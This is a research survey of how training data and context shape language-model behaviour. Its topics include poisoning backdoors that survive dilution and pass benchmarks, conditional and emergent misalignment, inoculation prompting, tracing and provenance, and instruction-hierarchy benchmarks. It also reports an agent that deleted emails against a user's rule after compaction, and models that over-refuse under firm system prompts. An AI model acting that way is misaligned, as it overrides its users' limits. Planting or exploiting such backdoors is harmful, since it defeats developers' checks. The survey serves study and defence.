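An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the number task, so only y, the effect of the name, influences the answer. At first, attributing the trait to the task is the easier way to fit the data, and the trait does not appear in conversation. The clean lists make that attribution harder, and the trait shifts to the name. In this example, y cannot exceed 0.5 however many clean lists the developer adds, and only more poisoned lists would raise that limit.

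The general formula for the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a and c are the penalties on the task and the trigger, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, adding 100,000 clean lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from 0.03 to 0.76. L measures the strength of the trait and not the share of German answers, so its closeness to the observed 72% means little. If q is 0, clean data changes nothing, which matches the result with general instructions.

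The formula predicts almost no effect from poisoned data alone, however much there is. But Gemma learned to answer in German when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones. The formula also doesn't explain why the effect vanished when the team used a simpler training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

Their language-model experiments cover only two small models, use data they constructed, and nearly all train an adapter instead of the full weights. Still, the results suggest a realistic way for the problem to arise by accident. A developer might combine text from several specialised teacher models, one of which has a hidden flaw. If the flawed teacher wrote only the drug-dose assistant's conversations about children, the topic of children could trigger the flaw, and tests on adult doses would miss it.

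### Why the number of harmful documents can matter more than their share

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model even when the rest of its training corpus is huge. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents.

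Larger models may offset the dilution by learning more from each example. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include the poisoned text to learn the backdoor. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. A second backdoor, which switched the model's language, weakened only slowly with further training on clean text.

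The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. A filter's recall therefore needs to be read alongside the number of harmful documents it misses, since a filter that catches 95% of them still leaves 250 if the corpus began with 5,000.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. It is not yet known whether a fixed number of documents could plant a more complex backdoor in a much larger model, or whether such a backdoor would survive full post-training. Clarke and colleagues also show that clean data can strengthen a backdoor if it supplies the right contrast, but they cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the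 effect.

Share does matter for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions of clean text:

Δ(ε) = P(ε) / P(0) − 1

Here ε is the share of corrupted tokens and P is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A model's size and how far its training had progressed affected how sensitive it was to a given share of corrupted tokens.

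A backdoor can leave a model's benchmark scores nearly unchanged. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones at every model size. At 4 billion weights, for example, the poisoned model scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Without the trigger, poisoned models showed the hidden behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples. A model card that lists only benchmark scores would not reveal the backdoor.

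### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting means training a model on examples that include an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, then using the model without that instruction. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

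They then trained models on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, using a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. When tested without that prompt, the models showed almost no broad misalignment, though they still wrote insecure code.

The likely reason is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. In an invented example, an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of an answer's first Spanish word from 1% to 90%. The training error for that word falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training changes the weights much less. A parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found the same selectivity when training rewarded answers for being both playful and brief. The inoculated model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

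The method works only if the instruction brings out the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to do so, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Developers also have to know which examples need the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the finished model showed more of the unwanted trait when sorting errors left bad examples without the instruction. This requirement is a serious limit when the data looks harmless, although Tan and colleagues blocked one backdoor without knowing which examples were poisoned, using an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token".

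### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

A simpler remedy is to train the model on good examples afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that gave misaligned answers on 17.7% of a test as a result of training on insecure code. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced that to 0.1%, and training on 120 correct health answers instead reduced it to 0.5%.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such fixes can hide part of the problem. They repeated the usual test questions with an added cue that resembled the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

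| Training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat, GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | Material for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

Later training on harmless chats worked best, leaving only a little misalignment. Mixing in harmless data was much less effective than it appeared on the ordinary test. The result in the third row also qualifies the original finding that a legitimate reason for insecure code prevents emergent misalignment.

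A cue that triggers misaligned answers can look innocent. GPT-4o was trained on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish dishes. Afterwards, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

Inoculation prompts can themselves trigger the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gives the model a Hitler persona, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models that had not been inoculated did so 31% of the time. When the training instruction was restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the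 persona back, though results varied widely between training runs.

These are small, artificial fine-tuning experiments, but Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training. That training probably uses the model's own outputs and includes written reasoning, and both features reduced the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. In one comparison, when given the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

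### Looking inside the trained model

Changes can appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its behaviour. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although their behavioural tests still measured 0% misalignment. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect in a student model trained only on poisoned number lists. The student never answered in German, but its internal activity had shifted slightly in the direction produced by an instruction to speak German.

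In both cases the researchers knew what to look for. Wang and colleagues also searched without using their misalignment test. They ranked features by how much more active they became on the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature was among the top 100 of about 2.1 million. Someone would still have to work out which of those 100 matter, and the team doesn't know whether that is possible for misbehaviour nobody has anticipated.

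Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Screening still helps find overtly harmful text, but a clean result is weak evidence that the finished model is aligned.

Developers therefore need to test the model after it has trained on the full mixture, using both standard questions and questions that imitate each source's format and subject. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining datasets, though they haven't tested this. Outsiders can test a finished product with questions, but they need the weights to examine its internal activity. Without a list of the training sources, they can only guess which cues to try.

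## Tracing outputs to training data and auditing where data came from

A list of training sources would help outsiders choose those cues and help developers find the text that caused a fault. Provenance records can supply the list, and tracing methods try to link a particular output to particular documents. Records work well for locating a source already known to be bad, but audits of public datasets show that they are often missing or wrong. Tracing is better at finding text related to an output than text that caused it. Neither method shows in advance what a model will learn.

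### What a provenance record contains

*PROV-XML* (Moreau, 2013), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability. For a training dataset, that means at least its source, creator and date, the licence or consent that covers it, the changes people made to it, and any datasets it was derived from.

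The table shows an invented record for 3,000 conversations that a developer might use to fine-tune the drug-dose assistant.

| Field | Part 1: 1,000 conversations | Part 2: 2,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Written for this dataset | Output of Model A, version of 2 March 2026 |
| Creator | Two staff pharmacists | The developer's data team |
| Date | January 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Parent data | Labels of 60 medicines | The same labels, plus 50 conversations from part 1 as examples |
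| Licence or consent | Pharmacists assigned their copyright by contract | Model A's terms of use, copy saved on 9 March |
| Transformations | Team removed names | Team removed duplicates; a pharmacist rejected 600 of 2,600 drafts; generation instructions on file |
| Intended use | Fine-tuning on adult doses | Fine-tuning on adult doses |
| Restrictions | Not for children's doses | Not for children's doses; not for training models that compete with Model A |

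The parent data matters most when something turns out to be wrong. If a manufacturer corrects one label, the developer can find every conversation that relied on the old version. If a pharmacist made a mistake in one of the 50 example conversations, Model A may have copied it, so the developer should check part 2 as well.

Two details in part 2 are easy to leave out. The exact model version matters because a model can pass on traits to a student model with the same base model, even through text unrelated to those traits. The generation instructions and later edits matter because a single rewriting step can determine whether the training works, as it did for Anthropic's advice dataset.

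### Formats that software can read

A developer with thousands of datasets needs provenance records that software can search and compare. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, wrote a standard for such records that applies in any industry. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by a co-chair of the committee now developing the standard, lists eight areas it covers: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The basic fields also include a unique identifier, where the data is processed and stored, and the method that produced it.

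In March 2025, the standards body OASIS (2025) announced that it would continue the work with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. It opened a first draft for public comment in May 2026, according to its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). The committee's *Call for Participation* describes tags for whole databases, tables and columns. These tags suit business records better than conversations, which are usually stored in one column. Separating the pharmacists' text from Model A's would therefore require a tag on every row or two files.

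Software developers already use a similar document, the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components with their origins and licences. Two of its main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI models and datasets. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that such formats specify what to record but assume that the information exists and is reliable.

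### Estimating which examples influenced an output

A provenance record links a dataset to its sources, but tracing an output to training data is harder because every training example has changed the same weights. Influence estimation approximates how the loss (the training error) on an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and let the developer train on n examples, adding a small extra weight ε to one of them:

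minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how the trained weights move as ε changes:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian H describes how those gradients themselves change, averaged over the training data. Removing the example altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the loss on an output z′ changes by about

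(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive result means that the model would find the output less likely without that example.

For example, a "model" might have a single weight θ, which estimates the maximum daily dose in grams. It trains on four leaflets, three giving 4 g and one giving 3 g, with loss ½(θ − x)². Training settles on the average, 3.75, and H is 1. The gradient is −0.25 for the output "4 g" and 0.75 for the 3 g leaflet, so the formula predicts that removing that leaflet will change the loss on "4 g" by −0.25 × 0.75 / 4, or −0.047. When the developer retrains without the leaflet, θ moves to 4 and the loss falls from 0.031 to 0. The formula correctly identifies that the leaflet pulled the model away from "4 g", but it overstates the effect because it extrapolates from a tiny change.

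The exact calculation is infeasible for a language model because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Researchers therefore use simpler methods. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares only gradients, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC breaks it into smaller matrices for each layer. The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop before then. Repeating the training with a different random seed can also change which examples appear influential.

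In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these three methods on cases where they already had good reason to think which training sentences mattered. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with one type of sentence removed, such as those containing a reflexive like "himself". If only the first model scored "The boy hurt himself" higher than "The boy hurt herself", it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences. A good method should then rank those sentences as influential.

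The results depended heavily on what the researchers were looking for. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the best figures were 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. Ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, which can be identified by the word itself, but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

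These figures also come from favourable conditions. The team ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, but someone investigating a real answer may not have both versions. Ranking by influence on the correct version alone worked about as well for facts but not for reflexives.

A traced training sentence that lacks the target construction isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by retraining models without the most influential indirect sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues report that accuracy fell more than when Dai and Zhou's team removed the same number of random sentences. This is good evidence that influence scores can find real causes, but the retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours even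 though the models were trained on comparatively little text.

Researchers have applied influence estimation to much larger models, with mixed success. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues used a version of K-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In the same year, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than keyword search at retrieving passages that state a fact. These methods can therefore rank documents for large models, but a high rank is only a reason to investigate a document and does not prove that it caused the output.

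*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make, even if other methods give contrary results. This matters if influence scores are used to decide who deserves payment for their data or blame for a fault.

### Finding the same words in the corpus

Text matching more simply checks whether part of a model's answer appears word for word in the training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo models, searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train one of them, including midtraining and post-training data.

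*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) sorts every position in the training corpus by the text that follows it, much like a dictionary, so it can locate a phrase without reading the whole corpus. It finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur verbatim in the corpus, then keeps the ones made of many or unusual words. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of average length (458 tokens) takes about 4.5 seconds.

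A user who reads in a model's output that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair can click on the phrase, see the training documents that contain it and often open the original web page. GPT-4o gave the first document shown an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3, and the top five an average of 1.50, so many matches are only loosely related.

Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching training document as the cause of an output or as a source that supports it. If the drug-dose assistant writes "up to 8 g a day is safe", the matching document could be an article debunking that claim. The model might also have produced the same words without that document, especially if the wording is common.

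Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many documents. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, although it did better on passages of 7 tokens.

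Text matching cannot link a model's stated love of owls to lists of numbers in its training data, because the two have no words in common. Influence estimation could find that link, since it compares effects on the weights, but none of these studies tested it on a case like this. Both methods require the training data, and influence estimation also requires the weights. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data or the weights.

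### Audits of dataset licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers, audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to reconstruct missing records (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). For each dataset, they gathered every licence given by hosting sites and papers, then looked for one that the dataset's creators had applied to the data and not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require attribution or require derivatives to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

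More than 70% of the datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and AI models, had no specified licence. The team's research cut the unspecified share from over 72% to 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed somewhere. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different category from the one the creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

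Model-written data comes with additional terms of use. The coding model WizardCoder, for example, was licensed for commercial use even though it was trained on OpenAI outputs that could not be used commercially. The Initiative's tool can filter datasets by such terms and generate a summary, called a Data Provenance Card, for a mixture of hundreds of datasets, which would take too long to document by hand. These cards cover less than datasheets, which also include topics such as a dataset's motivation and maintenance.

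Those figures are now three years old, but two audits from 2026 found that serious gaps remain. Jewitt and colleagues' February audit covered only datasets and models labelled with permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences still require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice, yet 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text.

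*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had declared licences, "share-alike" terms, which require derivatives to keep the same conditions, survived in only 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%), while permissive terms survived in 95.1%. The widely used text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache-2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

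The 2026 audits used different samples and definitions from the 2023 one, so comparing them doesn't show whether records have improved. Counting chains also gives popular datasets more weight. The most serious limit is that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets, and nobody can follow the chain for the rest.

### Restrictions on web crawling

Most pretraining text comes from web pages without a dataset licence, so auditors look for signs of consent on the sites themselves. They usually check robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. A site can use it to disallow specific crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, while still allowing search engines.

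*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024. It counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the AI-related organisations the study tracked. Three later counts give some idea of what has happened since. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) followed news sites until May 2025. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, covers 504 publishers, and AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites.

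| Sample | What the figure counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | Restricted tokens | Mid-2023 to April 2024 | About 1% to 5–7% |
| Their largest domains (Longpre and colleagues) | Restricted tokens | April 2023 to April 2024 | Under 3% to 20–33% |
| Reputable news sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | Sites barring any AI crawler | September 2023 to May 2025 | 23% to nearly 60% |
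| Publishers (IPTC) | Sites barring GPTBot | 2026 | 38.1% |
| Popular websites (AnswerIndex) | Sites barring GPTBot | November 2026 | 16.8% |

Restrictions rose steeply from 2023 and have continued to grow among news sites, but these samples are too different to form a single trend. The figures also depend on what counts as a restriction. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, then corrected this to 16.8% because it had counted sites that denied access to their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler. Under the relevant standard, a crawler may treat such a file as absent.

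Some restrictions may not reflect a deliberate choice by the site's owner. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now disallows AI training by default on ad-funded domains, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. A site's terms of service and robots.txt can also contradict each other. In 2024, terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, far more than robots.txt did.

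Compliance is voluntary, so crawlers can ignore the file. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare's 2025 report that the search company Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that barred its declared one. By contrast, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (October 2026) announced support for a shared signal that would let a site state its preferences to several companies at once, with implementation to follow in the coming months.

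Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. This may be the most important finding for behaviour control, because a developer that respects these restrictions and does nothing else could end up with a worse mix of news. The study did not train any models, so it doesn't show that the restrictions have made models less accurate. Developers can also buy licences from publishers or filter out unreliable sites.

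Sites can change their restrictions, so a useful record of a web page needs the crawl date and a copy of the site's terms and robots.txt from that day. A page in C4, crawled in April 2019, may come from a site that has since barred AI crawlers.

### How far provenance helps control behaviour

The clearest use of provenance records is removing data from a source with a known fault. If Model A turns out to be misaligned, the developer can search its records for everything Model A generated, including datasets that other teams built from its output. Deleting those files doesn't change a model that has already trained on them, so the developer must also retrain or correct that model.

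Even retraining without a source may not remove what the model learned from it. In a Wikipedia experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the filtered text lost 261 facts but gained others, partly because the deletions also removed wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. A model can often guess a fact from related text, so deleting the page an error was traced to may not remove the error.

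Records can also show whether a developer had the right to use a text. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence that its distributors had no authority to grant. In a case over pirated books, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Jewitt and colleagues report that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In that case, a record of where each copy came from would have mattered more than the licence label.

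Model-written text is hard to identify unless its creator recorded that a model wrote it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's records to select fine-tuning datasets that models had not written. Most web pages have no such record, and a person can publish a model's article under their own name.

Developers cannot predict from provenance records what a model will learn from its training data. Betley and colleagues' two sets of insecure code, for example, could have had almost identical records, yet they affected GPT-4o very differently. A developer can use a complete record to identify which source to leave out of a test run, but still has to do the run to find out what effect that source has.

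## Experiments on instructions and context management

Instructions in the context are easier to test than training sources. When the system prompt conflicted with a user's request in recent tests, the best models followed the system prompt more than 90% of the time, but weaker models often did not. In long sessions, software that shortens an agent's history can also delete the user's rules without anyone noticing.

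### How models distinguish kinds of text

An instruction affects a model's output through the context, without changing the model's weights. Nearly all current language models use attention, a calculation that lets each new token draw on earlier ones, including any instruction in the system prompt. Attention also let models trained on filtered text answer questions about biology papers when the context included an abstract.

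The software sends the model one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message starts and its type. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes four types: system messages, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs such as search results. OpenAI has since added developer messages for the deployer's instructions and puts its own in system messages.

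The markers don't enforce anything by themselves. A model has to learn in training that text after one marker outranks text after another.

### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, argued that models often gave text from users and web pages the same priority as the system prompt. They proposed a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i. Working down the ranking,

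Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Suppose the pharmacy's developer message forbids recommending doses above the label, and the user asks for an answer in Spanish. Many answers satisfy both instructions, so the model should give the label dose in Spanish. If the user asks for a dose above the label, no answer satisfies both, and the model should ignore that request. If one message asks for both Spanish and a higher dose, applying the formula literally would discard the whole message, but the model is meant to ignore only the request for a higher dose.

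OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which users can. For example, the model should generally comply when a user asks it to make fun of them, despite a default against abuse. The October 2026 revision also explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

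Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different messages and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The model became much better at keeping its system prompt confidential, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

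Guo and colleagues' newer method uses reinforcement learning. The tasks are simple, such as including the word "kiwi" in an answer, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong instruction. Another model writes the conflicting messages during training, and a short program checks each answer. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure.

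This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model's general quality also fell slightly, as its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 dropped from 71% to 66%.

### How well current models obey the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), produced for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others, a tool result contained an instruction the user had not given. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

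| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the time on similar tasks without a conflict, so the conflict causes most failures. Grok's results show that a deployer can't infer one kind of obedience from the other.

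A system prompt also controls some behaviours better than others. Models respected limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time on average, but respected a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. An assistant that must never send an email is therefore safer without an email tool than with an instruction not to use one.

Models obeyed a system rule 78.3% of the time when it was stated plainly, and 93.2% of the time when it came with clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but this doesn't show that models broke the rule more often, because they then had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule.

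Firmer instructions can make a model too cautious, as the dosing checklist did with GPT-5.4-mini. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts generally change how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Deployers also need to test a new instruction on requests the model should accept.

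Agents can receive instructions from many sources, including configuration files and other agents. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models openly conflicting instructions with up to 12 numbered priority levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks.

That score partly reflects strict marking, because breaking one rule fails the task. The coding tasks have six winning style rules on average, so a model that obeyed each rule 90% of the time would pass only about 53% of them (0.9⁶), even if all its code worked. But accuracy also fell when the team added levels and conflicts while keeping the number of winning rules fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1 points between the easiest and hardest versions, so ranking the instructions is itself difficult.

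Some models barely use the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system message, those that favour the user, and those unaffected by the type of message. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity predicted which side it would follow. Shifting that activity raised the rate at which it obeyed the system message from 13% to 53% in a test of four conflicts. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that models often ignore the formal ranking but respond strongly to social cues, such as a claim of authority or consensus.

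### What happens as the context grows

Early studies looked at where in the context a fact appears. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that many models used information at the beginning or end of the context better than information in the middle, as the online primer *Context Engineering* recounts.

Later tests still find that models do worse with longer contexts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points, and most models made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air's accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, and one model did not get worse.

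Competing passages may reduce performance more than length itself does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that they account for most of the loss, and that adding neutral text causes no loss when a model only has to find a fact.

A simplified calculation shows why. Attention gives each earlier token a score for its relevance, and softmax turns the scores into shares. Suppose the correct dose limit scores 10. If the context also contains 100,000 unrelated tokens that score −5 each, the correct limit still gets 97% of the attention. If it instead contains ten other dose limits that score 9 each, the correct one gets 21%. These scores are invented, and a real model combines many such calculations. A deployer may therefore gain more from removing outdated leaflets than from shortening the right one.

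Old values of the same fact also compete in this way. The paper cites earlier work in which accuracy fell towards zero as a value changed repeatedly. A user who reports each new dose to the drug-dose assistant creates a small version of this problem.

A model can find a fact in its input and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Llama3-8B's accuracy on one task fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% as the input grew, while its ability to retrieve the evidence fell by only 8%. The models in that study were small and are now old, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models.

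There is less evidence about how well models keep to a system prompt over a long conversation. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, on which models followed instructions less well as the context grew. It also mentions a blog's curve that shows compliance collapsing between the fifth and twentieth turns, but that curve is only an illustration. Deployers can measure the effect in their own product by asking the same test questions at the start of a conversation and again after 50 or 200 turns.

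### A rule that disappears from a long session

Developers can reduce what a model has to read by selecting text, reordering it, compressing it, storing it outside the context or dividing it among separate agents. Compression is standard in coding agents and poses the clearest risk to instructions. In a process called compaction, the software has a model summarise the history when it nears a set limit, then discards the original and continues from the summary.

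Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested it on an email agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. One session went as follows:

1. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "Don't act until I tell you to."
2. The agent listed and read emails, which filled up the context. It deleted nothing.
3. The context passed 100,000 tokens, and the model summarised it. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and left out the user's rule.
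4. The user prompted the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The agent deleted 10 emails.

The model's weights were the same throughout all 100 sessions. The agent never deleted an email before the summary, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary dropped the rule from the model's context in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%).

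Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar losses with stronger models. Their agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, deriving their version from it or going online. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep such constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

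Losses build up because each summary draws on the previous one. If every summary kept a rule with probability r, the rule would survive k summaries with probability rᵏ. The first summaries kept about 69% of the rules. At that rate, under 3% would remain after ten summaries, but about 36% did. Differences between models probably explain much of this gap, since an average over models that keep more rules and models that keep fewer falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

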